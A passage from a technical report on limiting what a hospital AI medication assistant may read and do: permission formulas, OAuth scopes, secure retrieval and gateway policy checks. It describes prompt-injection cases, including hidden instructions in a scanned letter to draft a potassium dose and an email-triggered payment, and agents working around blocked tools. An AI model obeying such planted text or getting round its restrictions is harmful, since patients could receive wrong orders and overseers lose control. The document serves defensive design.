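The assistant can read what it needs and create the draft. Its own role does not allow it to sign or stop an order, and the grant does not allow it to message the pharmacy, which this task does not require.

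Later, the ward clerk asks the assistant to tell the pharmacy when the same patient is going home and to include a list of her medicines. The software that writes the grant mistakenly includes the medication list:

{3, 7} ∩ {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} ∩ {1, 3, 7} = {3, 7}

The assistant can send the discharge date but cannot open the medication list. A correct grant would have left the list out, because a clerk cannot pass on a permission he or she does not have. Checking the user's role again at each request catches this kind of mistake, as well as later changes, such as a physician moving to another ward while a task is running.

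The formula will sometimes block a reasonable request. A clerk arranging transport may need to know whether the discharge medicines are ready, and the answer may be in a record that clerks cannot open. The hospital could add a narrow permission to the clerk's role, such as "read whether discharge medicines are ready". Letting the assistant use its own wider access to answer would recreate the confused deputy problem.

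### What the formula does not catch

The formula applies to one operation at a time, but some harm comes from combining operations. A nurse may be allowed to read a patient's medication list and to send messages to the pharmacy. If delivery staff can also read those messages, an assistant that uses both permissions could reveal to them that the patient takes HIV medicines.

An agent can also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. For example, Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer relationships that no single source disclosed. None of the mechanisms they reviewed limits the total use of information according to the original task. Keeping a history of the session is a partial remedy. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that uses such a history to reject prohibited combinations of actions,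 but someone still has to identify the dangerous combinations beforehand.

The formula also leaves out why the agent chose a step. Suppose a scanned letter contains hidden text with instructions for AI systems to draft an order for a high dose of potassium. Dr Patel's grant permits draft orders for that patient, so the request passes all three tests. The formula still limits the damage, because the assistant cannot sign the draft. The hospital needs other controls to detect that the order came from the letter and not from Dr Patel.

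### Tokens and FHIR scopes

The EHR can enforce these limits only if it receives them in a form that software can check. One such form is an access token, which is data that a program sends with each request to show what it may do. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access, an authorisation server issues the token and the EHR accepts or rejects requests that carry it, so the assistant does not need the user's password.

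A token that expires after a few minutes is less useful to a thief than a permanent key. NIST also recommends tying a token to its sender. One method, DPoP, requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token does not work by itself.

Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through. The hospital should therefore end Dr Patel's grant when the assistant completes the draft, even if the token has 20 minutes left.

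OAuth describes permissions as scopes. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the specification for connecting apps to an EHR through FHIR, builds each scope from a context, a type of record and a set of letters. The letters stand for create, read, update, delete and search. These examples come from the specification:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's observations, such as laboratory results |
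| `patient/Observation.c` | Add observations for one patient, without permission to read them |
| `user/Appointment.cruds` | Manage all appointments that the user can access |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Read and search observations across a health system with no user involved |
| `patient/*.rs` | Read and search every type of data about one patient |

The EHR supplies the patient's identifier when the app starts, and all the patient scopes then apply to that person. This suits a task grant for bed 12. The asterisk in the last example is riskier, because it also covers types of data that the hospital adds later. The specification gives genetic data as an example.

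Scopes can implement part of the formula. Under the SMART rules, a user scope never gives an app more access than the user's permissions allow. The hospital can set the agent's limit by restricting which scopes the authorisation server can issue to the assistant. It can then set the task grant by issuing only some of those scopes for a particular request. SMART does not define users' underlying permissions, so the hospital still has to maintain its roles in the EHR.

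Scopes are often broader than the task requires. HL7 notes that an app with permission to add blood pressure readings through `patient/Observation.c` can add other observations too. Similarly, FHIR stores draft and active medication orders as the same type of record, so without a filter, permission to create drafts also covers active orders. SMART allows filters on scopes, and filtering by order status might help if the EHR supports it. Otherwise, the EHR or gateway has to check that each new order is a draft.

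Filters also have limits. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out how American systems should use FHIR, shows how to restrict a scope to laboratory observations. It warns that the scope will include every record labeled as laboratory, even those that also belong to another category.

Restricted access can also mislead the assistant. When a user lacks permission to see some results, the EHR may return a successful response that omits those results. An assistant that receives no potassium result might tell the nurse that the laboratory has not done the test. It should say that it found no result it could access, unless the EHR confirms that none exists.

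### Keeping credentials away from the model

If the language model can read a token, hostile text may cause it to copy the token into a message. The model may also receive a password from the user. NIST warns that some agents can ask users for more information during a task, which could lead a user to enter one in the conversation.

A safer design keeps the credentials in a separate program. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system in which an intermediary makes requests for the agent without revealing reusable credentials. In another design, SUDP, a user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

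On the ward, the assistant would send the gateway a request to create a draft for bed 12. The gateway would check the request, add the token and forward the request to the EHR. Hostile text could still prompt a request that the grant allows, but it could not make the model reveal the token, because the model would never have received it.

### Tasks with no user present

Some work continues after the user leaves. In the earlier example, a nurse asks the assistant to message the pharmacy when a blood result arrives, but the nurse's shift ends first. SMART's `online_access` scope lets an app obtain new tokens only while the user remains online, whereas `offline_access` lets it keep doing so after the user has gone.

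The hospital should not treat offline access as permission to finish every task. If the nurse's role applies only on shift, the nurse's permissions end with the shift, and the assistant has to stop. The nurse could hand the task to a colleague, whose permissions would then apply under a new grant.

Other jobs never have a user. The hospital might run a background agent that watches for dangerous potassium results at night. SMART provides system scopes for this, and the EHR limits them according to a policy for that particular program. In the formula, the user's role drops out and a standing grant from the hospital replaces the task grant:

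effective permissions = permissions of the agent's role ∩ standing grant

With one limit gone, the agent's role needs to be narrower. The night monitor could have permission to read potassium results and alert the physician on call, but not to draft orders or read the rest of the chart. It should also have a named owner and an identity separate from the daytime assistant's. If the two shared an identity, the assistant could use the monitor's access to every patient during an ordinary conversation with a clerk.

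### Passing work to sub-agents

An agent can also give part of its work to another agent. Some systems can create sub-agents on their own to handle specific subtasks, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Authority should only shrink as it passes down. If *E* is the set of permissions the assistant has now, then a sub-agent should have

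*E*(sub-agent) = *E* ∩ permissions of the sub-agent's role ∩ subtask grant

If the assistant asks a sub-agent to find recent potassium results for Dr Patel's task, the sub-agent needs permission only to read laboratory results (operation 2), not to create drafts.

Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen when an agent passes on a task without its limits. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can verify the sub-agent's identity but cannot detect that the request began as text in an email.

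Some tokens can prevent this expansion. A macaroon, for example, carries its own restrictions, and an agent can add limits before passing it on but cannot remove existing ones. In Surapani and colleagues' comparison of ten families of mechanisms, only the family that includes macaroons fully met the requirement that authority shrink at each step, within the setting it was designed for. The evidence came from single organisations, whereas a hospital's assistant and an outside vendor's agent may not describe permissions in the same terms, which makes it hard for either to verify the other's limits. Zhou and Zhang add that the cryptography stops later expansion but cannot correct an initial grant that a model made too broad.

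Withdrawing authority is harder when several tasks share a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who delegated to whom as a network. If one delegation ends, a shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as another valid path of delegation supports that access. On a ward, if Dr Patel's delegation ends, the sub-agent should stop working on Dr Patel's request but continue with the pharmacist's.

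### Work on standards for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work on these questions in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and how to link its identity to a person who approves its work. The standards they were considering include OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

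The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and systems that only use retrieval-augmented generation. A hospital could therefore find it useful for an assistant that drafts orders, but would need other guidance for a tool that only answers questions from documents.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The page offers a summary of the responses but no practice guide.

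Other groups are working on parts of the problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that people expect more detailed results from identity systems than current deployments provide. NIST's August post describes several efforts to close that gap:

- Rich Authorization Requests extend OAuth so that a token can describe a specific transaction, such as one draft order for one patient.
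- Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the limits on a request through a chain of people and agents.
- AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, gives software a common way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow a request.
- The FIDO Alliance, known for passwordless login, is exploring credentials that link a consumer's agent to that consumer, but this work is at an early stage.

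Hospitals have reasons to act before these efforts finish. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that experts worry an outsider could take over an agent working under a physician's supervision and use it to move between clinical systems. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the security company Imprivata, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time. Imprivata has a commercial interest in such controls, but NIST gives similar advice and notes that organisations can issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens with existing standards.

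## Limiting what the AI can retrieve

The task grant sets which records the medication assistant may read, and the software that searches for those records has to enforce it. This is fairly simple for structured data, because a FHIR request for laboratory results identifies the patient, and the EHR can refuse the request if the grant doesn't cover it. Free-text notes are harder, because the assistant usually searches for them by meaning.

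Suppose the hospital adds a "search clinical notes" operation to the ward's role matrix and allows it for physicians, nurses, pharmacists and the assistant. Dr Patel asks whether the patient in bed 12 has ever reacted badly to potassium tablets. The answer is in a nurse's note from last year, which mentions "stomach pain after the replacement tablets" but doesn't contain the word potassium.

To find such a note, software splits the hospital's notes into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A vector database stores the vectors, usually with an index that speeds up the search. When Dr Patel asks the question, software converts it into a vector too, the database returns the passages with the closest vectors, and the model answers from them. Closeness doesn't depend on whether Dr Patel is allowed to read a passage,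 so a note about another patient's reaction to potassium may match the question better than anything in the right patient's record.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule for a secure search as

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *D* is the set of documents, *q* the question, *u* the user, θ the lowest acceptable relevance and *P* the policy check. Every secure design has to meet both conditions. Designs differ in when they test the permission, and this affects what the search costs and what it misses.

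### Where to put the permission filter

A hospital can check permissions **after the search**. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, describes this as the most common approach. The database searches every note in the hospital and returns, say, the 25 closest passages. Software then checks whether Dr Patel may read each one and sends the permitted ones to the model. The hospital needs only one copy of the data and can add the check to an existing system.

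All 25 passages may concern other patients, in which case the filter removes them all and the model receives nothing. Dr Patel may then read in the model's answer that the record shows no reaction. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect by fetching five times as many passages as they needed and then filtering. Recall, the share of the best permitted passages that the search returned, fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 passages and 0.2% with 50,000.

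A late filter is also the only thing keeping a forbidden passage from the model, because the database has already released it. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates late filtering the weakest of three common patterns. Even a working filter can leak information indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks that measure how long a database takes to process and filter a query. That time can depend on data the user isn't allowed to see.

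**Before the search**, the software works out what Dr Patel may read and tells the database to search only that. Each passage has labels, so the search might be limited to passages labelled with the patient in bed 12 and the type "clinical note". If the labels list the staff who may read a passage, the hospital has to rewrite them whenever a care team changes. It can avoid this by recording only the patient and the type of note, which rarely change, and having the software look up the care team when the question arrives.

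Searching one patient's notes may not require an index. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, found that comparing the question with every vector was faster than using an index for groups of up to about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors. Many patients probably have few enough notes to fit within that limit. The search would then find all the closest permitted passages because it would check every permitted passage.

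**Inside the database engine.** Some databases offer row-level security, in which an administrator writes the permission rule once and the database applies it to every query, so programmers don't have to remember to filter each search. The gateway passes on Dr Patel's identity and grant, the assistant's software runs an ordinary search, and the database returns only permitted rows.

According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), PostgreSQL and SQL Server have row-level security built in, whereas MySQL needs a workaround that provides most of the same protection. Row-level security doesn't guarantee an efficient search, because the engine may find the closest passages first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. This protects the data but can miss results, just as a late filter does. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the vector search itself.

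The hospital can build a separate index for each role, such as one for physicians and another for clerks. When Dr Patel asks about the patient in bed 12, software sends the question to the physicians' index, which contains only passages that physicians as a group may read. The search doesn't have to go through billing records, but the hospital must store each passage in the index of every role that may read it. The physicians' index also covers all the hospital's patients, so the search still needs a filter to limit results to that patient.

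Researchers are also trying to build permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform vectors differently under each policy, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy.

### What separate indexes cost

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, compared these designs on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. They generated permissions in four patterns and measured storage relative to one shared index:

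| Permission pattern | Average share a user may read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random, up to 3 roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Two-layer, up to 3 roles | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Two-layer, up to 9 roles | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for one index per role, 27 times the shared index, so the exact multiple is uncertain. The last column matters more for a hospital because it shows what happens when the groups become very specific. Searches were fastest with one index per combination of roles, but only slightly faster than with one index per role.

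HoneyBee is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for each role. It starts with a shared index and repeatedly moves roles into new indexes, choosing the split that saves the most search time for the storage it adds. With hierarchical roles, this made searches up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security, with 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, searches were only 1.3 times faster and needed 1.9 times the storage. The method works best when roles have clearly different needs.

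Han and colleagues explain why forbidden passages slow a search. They estimate the cost of searching an index as

cost = *a* log(index size) + *b* (candidates examined) + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the hardware and data. A larger index adds little, because its size enters only through the logarithm. But if a role may read only one passage in 20, the search has to examine about 20 times as many candidates to find enough permitted ones. If the patient in bed 12 has 500 passages in an index of a million, the multiplier is 2,000, and a search that would normally examine 100 candidates has to examine 200,000.

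The VEDA system groups passages that exactly the same set of roles may read, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. A search starts with indexes that contain only permitted passages and looks further into mixed indexes only if they might hold a closer match. With a target of 10% extra storage, VEDA was about 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee, depending on the dataset.

VEDA also had higher recall when the question resembled material the role could not read. Its recall stayed at 99% or higher, while recall for a shared index and HoneyBee fell to between 90% and 93%. Dr Patel's question fits this case because the closest notes may belong to other patients. A shared index was better for users who could read most of the data, and Han and colleagues switch to it when a user's permissions cover more than 80% of the collection.

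These tests used artificial permissions on image data, research papers, book reviews and Wikipedia. The methods also rely on fairly stable roles, whereas a care team can change every shift. A hospital should therefore keep separate indexes for a few stable classes of record, such as clinical notes, billing and specially protected notes, and filter by patient within each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar arrangement for an insurance officer who may see only the claims in her queue. That arrangement filters by label, checks the results again after the search, and keeps the restricted class separate.

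### How much leaks without a filter

Arceo and Narsing tested leakage in a system shared by three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. In 300 probes per set-up, a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98 to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the filter was on.

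The probes sought forbidden material, so the result does not measure how often ordinary questions would leak it. In a separate test with artificial vectors that were very similar across departments, 52% of queries leaked without a filter. Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompt injections, such as false claims of authority. Without the filter, these obtained forbidden passages in 62 to 80% of attempts. None succeeded with the filter, because the wording of a request does not change what it permits. The filter and its identity check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model's reply took several seconds.

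The check has to run on a server that the user does not control. A filter on a ward computer stopped the leaks equally well in the test, but a compromised computer could skip it.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, gives a less clear result. It reports that filtering after the search exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of base queries. The figure comes from Namboothiri, who argues that permissions should determine which documents are searched.

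By contrast, Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when they tested late filtering, and neither did *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested stored memories instead of documents. The results probably differ because the tests define exposure differently. A later filter cannot lower the exposure rate if a forbidden passage counts as exposed once the search fetches it, but a working filter can reduce the rate to zero if the passage counts only when it reaches the model. The 86.1% is therefore a reason to filter early, but not an estimate of how often a model would receive forbidden records.

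The survey also reports a result from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which simulated bugs in an application's filter. Row-level security cut leakage from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The 0.2% is two queries, and it reflects the bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, not the rate in real systems. They built both versions, with and without row-level security, in PostgreSQL and did not test a commercial vector database.

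Their sample query also includes the permission conditions in its text, so a programmer could leave them out. The protection is stronger if the database adds them automatically. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that moving the filter into the database engine removes one kind of mistake.

### Asking a model to enforce the roles

A hospital could instead describe the roles to a language model and let it decide who may know what. Staff would not have to label every note, and the model might recognise sensitive content that a label misses.

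In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each character class, such as wizard or cleric, could read only its own spells. A model checked each question against the user's role before the search and checked the answer afterwards. On 389 questions, the best version made the right decision 85% of the time, while a conventional filter that matched roles to labels scored 91%.

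The kind of error matters more than the total. The reported recall implies that the best version of ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 test questions it should have blocked, and the conventional filter let through about five. In most of its errors, the conventional filter failed to answer a permitted question. Some of its errors were unrelated to permissions and occurred because the search missed a relevant document or the model answered from what it had learned in training.

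*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) added four roles, ranging from full access to very little, to two collections of questions about databases. A model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. In one collection, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, refused 71% of the forbidden requests when it decided in a single step, and 86% when a second model call checked the query against the policy. In the other collection, the second call raised the figure from 76% to 95%, but more than a fifth of the refusals were wrong.

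The researchers also trained models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. This gave a better balance between refusing and answering correctly, but longer and more complex policies made every method less reliable. They describe earlier systems, including PermLLM and AdapterSwap, that attach a separately trained add-on to a model for each domain or access level. These systems tend to assume clear boundaries between domains, and someone has to maintain all the add-ons. That would be impractical for care teams that change every shift.

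The models in those studies are now old or small. Newer ones do better but still make mistakes. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on twelve workplace tasks in which access depended on a condition. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in November 2026, read records too early in 13.9% of runs. With a checklist it made no such mistakes, although the improvement was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

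A failure rate of this size is too high for the only barrier around patient records. The hospital can still use a model as an extra check, for example to flag a note that seems mislabeled. It should not let the model override a refusal by the filter.

### What a correct filter can miss

A filter does not check whether its labels are correct. If a clerk scans a letter into the wrong patient's record, the filter will show the letter to that patient's care team every time. Liu and colleagues report that some systems that follow links between documents remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the labels were wrong. The hospital should copy labels directly from the EHR, update them when staff correct the record, and withhold any passage without a label.

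When staff remove a note from the EHR, its vectors may stay in the search index. Liu and colleagues describe research in which deleted vectors remained until the operator rebuilt the index, and an attacker with access to the vectors could reconstruct some of the text. Removing a note therefore has to include removing its vectors.

Summaries and memories create a less obvious gap. Suppose the assistant tells Dr Patel that a patient's discharge depends on a potassium result, then saves this in a memory that all its users share. The original result is closed to the ward clerk, but the saved sentence carries no label. A safe starting rule is

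readers(summary) ⊆ readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

so that only people who may read every source may read the summary. This can be too strict, because one protected note would close a whole discharge summary to most of the ward. An authorised clinician then has to decide what the summary may include. Rewording alone does not solve the problem. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a filter removed all long copied phrases from a model's answers, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48% of the hidden facts.

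Memory needs its own filter. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, unfiltered memory placed forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 model inputs. Filtering memories before ranking them removed all the forbidden items and lost no useful results compared with filtering afterwards. This test used only a few distracting items, so it doesn't contradict the steep losses that Arceo and Narsing found with late filtering in larger collections.

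If a nurse hands a tablet to a clerk, answers given to the nurse may still be in the model's input. The assistant should start a new conversation when the user changes, and recheck the user's access to stored material each time it uses it. The hospital should also avoid training a shared model on patient notes, because a retrieval filter can't control what a model has already learned.

Users can sometimes infer restricted facts from records they are allowed to see. A nurse who cannot open a patient's psychiatric notes may see clozapine on the medication list and infer schizophrenia, which the drug mainly treats. Hiding the drug would protect the diagnosis but could lead to a dangerous drug interaction. The hospital therefore has to accept that people who see the list may infer the diagnosis, and limit who can see it.

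### Care teams, protected notes and emergencies

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate, outside the model, that checks both the user's role and the user's relationship to the patient. The gate never reads the text of the request, so hidden instructions in a letter cannot change its decision. An accountable authority writes the policy. On a ward, that authority would be the hospital's privacy and clinical leaders.

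The task grant then narrows the search to one patient, which fits the minimum necessary standard and keeps the model from mixing up patients. A pharmacist who covers the whole hospital needs a wider relationship rule, but each task grant can still cover just one patient.

In the United States, HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes stronger protection than ordinary clinical records when a mental health professional keeps them apart from the main record. Anyone other than the clinician who wrote them needs the patient's written authorisation for most uses. The definition of psychotherapy notes excludes prescriptions, so a psychiatrist's medication orders remain in the ordinary record. The medication assistant has little need for the psychotherapy notes, so the hospital can leave them out of the index.

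Federal rules generally require a patient's consent before an addiction treatment programme shares their records, except in medical emergencies. But those records may show that the patient takes methadone, which can be dangerous with other sedating medicines. If the assistant has no access to these records, it should tell clinicians that its medication list may be incomplete. It should give this warning for every patient, because a warning that appeared only when a protected record existed would reveal that the patient had one.

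Suppose a physician runs to a collapsed patient on another ward. She is not on the patient's care team, so the filter returns nothing. She uses break-glass access to open the record under her own name and gives a reason.

The assistant should have no tool for starting this process. An agent whose search is blocked may try another way to get the data, and it could follow a hidden instruction to declare an emergency. Once the physician has opened the record, the hospital can issue a short-lived, read-only task grant for that patient. The emergency widens the physician's permissions but not the assistant's role, so the assistant still cannot read psychotherapy notes.

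Reviewers also need to see what the assistant retrieved. A physician might open five notes in an emergency, while one search by the assistant could send the model passages from 50 notes. If staff use break-glass access hundreds of times a week, nobody can review each case properly. A hospital can count break-glass events in its EHR logs before it connects the assistant. Frequent use on one ward may mean that the care-team list is out of date, in which case correcting the list would help more than reviewing every access.

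### The same question from a physician and a clerk

Dr Patel and the ward clerk both ask the assistant whether the patient in bed 12 is still going home on Thursday. Each has a task grant that covers everything the question requires, within the limits of their role.

| Record | For the physician | For the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Planned discharge date | Retrieved | Retrieved |
| This morning's potassium result | Retrieved | Blocked by the clerk's role |
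| Medication list | Retrieved | Blocked by the clerk's role |
| Ward notes about bed 12 | Relevant passages retrieved | Blocked by the clerk's role |
| Psychotherapy notes | Not in the assistant's index | Not in the assistant's index |
| Notes about bed 14 | Outside the task grant | Outside the task grant |

The assistant tells Dr Patel that discharge is still planned for Thursday, but that the patient has low potassium and, according to a ward note, needs another test first. It tells the clerk only that discharge is planned for Thursday. The potassium result never enters the model's input for the clerk's question, so rewording the question cannot extract it.

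The answer the clerk gets is correct but could mislead someone booking transport. The assistant could advise the clerk to confirm the date with the nurse in charge. It should include this advice in every discharge answer it gives a clerk, because if the advice appeared only when a test result was abnormal, the clerk could work out that something was wrong.

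## Checking each action before it runs

A retrieval filter limits what the medication assistant can read, but the assistant can still draft an incorrect order even when it has read only the right records. The hospital therefore also needs to check each write against the user's role, the task grant and the details of the request.

### One order, from proposal to record

Dr Patel asks the assistant to draft a potassium replacement for the patient in bed 12. Calls of this kind already have a fairly standard form. For example, *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with health records, gives them tools that create medication orders through FHIR. The assistant's call might look like this:

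```
create_medication_order
    patient:  7741
    drug:     potassium chloride
    route:    oral
    dose:     40 mmol, once
    status:   draft
```

The call then goes through six steps:

1. The model writes the call. At this point it is only text, and nothing has changed in the EHR.
2. The call reaches the gateway, which is the enforcement point. The gateway rejects it if a field is missing or malformed.
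3. The gateway looks up the facts that the decision needs, such as Dr Patel's current role, the task grant, the patient's allergies and the pharmacy's dose limits.
4. Policy software compares the call and these facts with the hospital's rules. This is the policy check, and it returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For some actions it instead tells the gateway to wait for a person's approval.
5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway adds its access token and sends the order to the EHR, which applies its own permissions as well.
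6. The gateway returns the EHR's reply, or the reason for the refusal, to the model.

The rule in step 4 could be:

```
ALLOW create_medication_order IF
    the user's role, the assistant's role and the task grant
        all include "create draft medication order"
    AND order.patient = grant.patient
    AND order.status = "draft"
    AND drug_class(order.drug) is in grant.drug_classes
    AND order.dose <= pharmacy_limit(order.drug, order.route, order.patient)
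    AND the EHR shows an allergy check for this patient and drug
        in the last 24 hours, with no conflict
OTHERWISE
    DENY and return the condition that failed
```

The first condition is the formula for effective permissions. The rest depend on the contents of the order. The model supplies the order, but the grant, the drug's class, the dose limit and the allergy check come from systems the model can't edit. If the call had a field called "allergies checked", the model could enter "yes" by mistake, or because a scanned letter contained an instruction to do so. The rule should also deny the order when a fact is missing, for example when the pharmacy has set no limit for the drug.

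A hospital may struggle to get permission to write to its own record system. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinGuard*, a Duke University framework for checking clinical agents' actions, that record vendors have broadly standardised read access. Vendors still restrict writes, such as placing orders, and hospitals have to negotiate them by contract.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

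Policy software gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, however persuasive the request. If the hospital put the same rule in the model's instructions instead, the model would be checking an order it had just proposed, and it could misjudge that order just as it can misjudge access to records.

The gateway also has to control every route to the record. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. An agent blocked from creating an order through the approved tool might try a web browser or a general tool for sending requests. Those attempts fail if only the gateway holds credentials for writing to the EHR.

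Wu and colleagues use the same separation. Their coordinating agent can propose actions but has no permission to carry them out, and people write the rules that determine which proposals go ahead. The checks added little delay. With 32 clients using the system at once, the median rule check took 13 milliseconds, while the model took 26.8 seconds to write its proposal.

### Why a list of permitted tools is too coarse

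Many agent systems control actions by listing the tools each agent may use. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) includes such a list in a three-layer design for agents that follow patients through heart and lung surgery. The first layer labels every tool as read, write or escalate, and sets how much human involvement it needs. The second gives each agent a fixed list of tools. The third is a safety filter that checks every call against the agent's limits before the call runs and logs any attempt to exceed them.

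The list would stop the monitoring agent from reassigning beds, because the agent has no tool for that. A list alone could not allow a 40 mmol dose of potassium while blocking a 400 mmol dose, since both use the same tool. Blocking only the larger dose requires a condition on the call's arguments, which are the values passed to the tool.

The surgical design is a proposal that nobody has yet put into practice, and its written policy contains a contradiction that is easy to miss. One passage requires a clinician's digital signature before an agent writes any observation to the record, but another lets an agent log routine observations without confirmation. A programmer would have to decide which applies before writing the rule.

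Conditions can also disappear between one system and the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential and would accept a message to Bob. The same thing happens on the ward if a grant for one potassium draft becomes a FHIR scope for creating any medication order. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a subset, which in simplified form is

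effects the software allows ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

If the EHR cannot check the drug and dose, the gateway must do so before sending the request. The hospital also has to repeat this comparison when a vendor updates a tool, because the tool can start forwarding data to another service even if its name and arguments stay the same.

A further condition can restrict where a value comes from. In the earlier example, a scanned letter contained hidden instructions to draft a high dose of potassium. A dose limit would block an extreme amount but not a smaller unwanted one. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system whose rules specify which sources may supply sensitive arguments. The hospital could require the drug's name to come from Dr Patel's message or an approved protocol. This works only if the software can trace each value to its source, which becomes difficult when a model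 combines or rewrites several documents.

Names can cause a similar problem. "Bed 12" may refer to a different patient by the time an order runs, so the gateway should convert the bed number to a patient identifier before the check and confirm that the order reaches the same patient. ZTAC, another system in the survey, does this for coding agents by identifying the exact target before the decision and checking it again when it is used.

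### How much of a policy code can enforce

*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many safety requirements ordinary code can enforce. A symbolic guardrail is a fixed check like the ward rule above. The alternative is a neural guardrail, usually a second language model that judges what the agent is doing.

To find policies to study, they first searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, of agent safety and security. In 49 of them the agent received no safety policy, and in 19 it received only broad goals, such as keeping the "highest level of discretion". Together these make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only five had concrete rules that applied to the agent generally, and four of those were about customer service.

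Hong and colleagues chose two of the five and wrote a third policy for MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with medical records. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements for this policy, and an automated hazard analysis added 38. The researchers then removed statements that only gave information, concerned the wider system or described something that the tools made impossible, and judged whether code could enforce the rest.

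| Agent | Requirements in scope | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

For a hospital, 60% is a better guide than the headline figure of 74%, although no clinician wrote or reviewed the medical policy. A real hospital's policy might have more rules that require clinical judgment, or more simple prohibitions.

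Most of the enforceable requirements needed only simple code. Checks on arguments covered 47% of the enforceable medical requirements and 81% of the airline ones. Most of the others needed a fixed format, a built-in confirmation step or a standard message. Only five requirements, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of events or how information moves.

Hong and colleagues then tested agents with and without these checks. For the medical agent, they coded checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark's software already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dose units for different medicines. The dose limit in the ward rule also depends on medical knowledge, so the hospital's pharmacists would have to supply it.

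Every agent had the full policy in its instructions. A run counted as unsafe if the agent attempted at least one action that broke a requirement the code could enforce.

| Test and model | Unsafe without guardrails | Unsafe with guardrails | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
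| Medical, GPT-5, two general tools | 39% | 0% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
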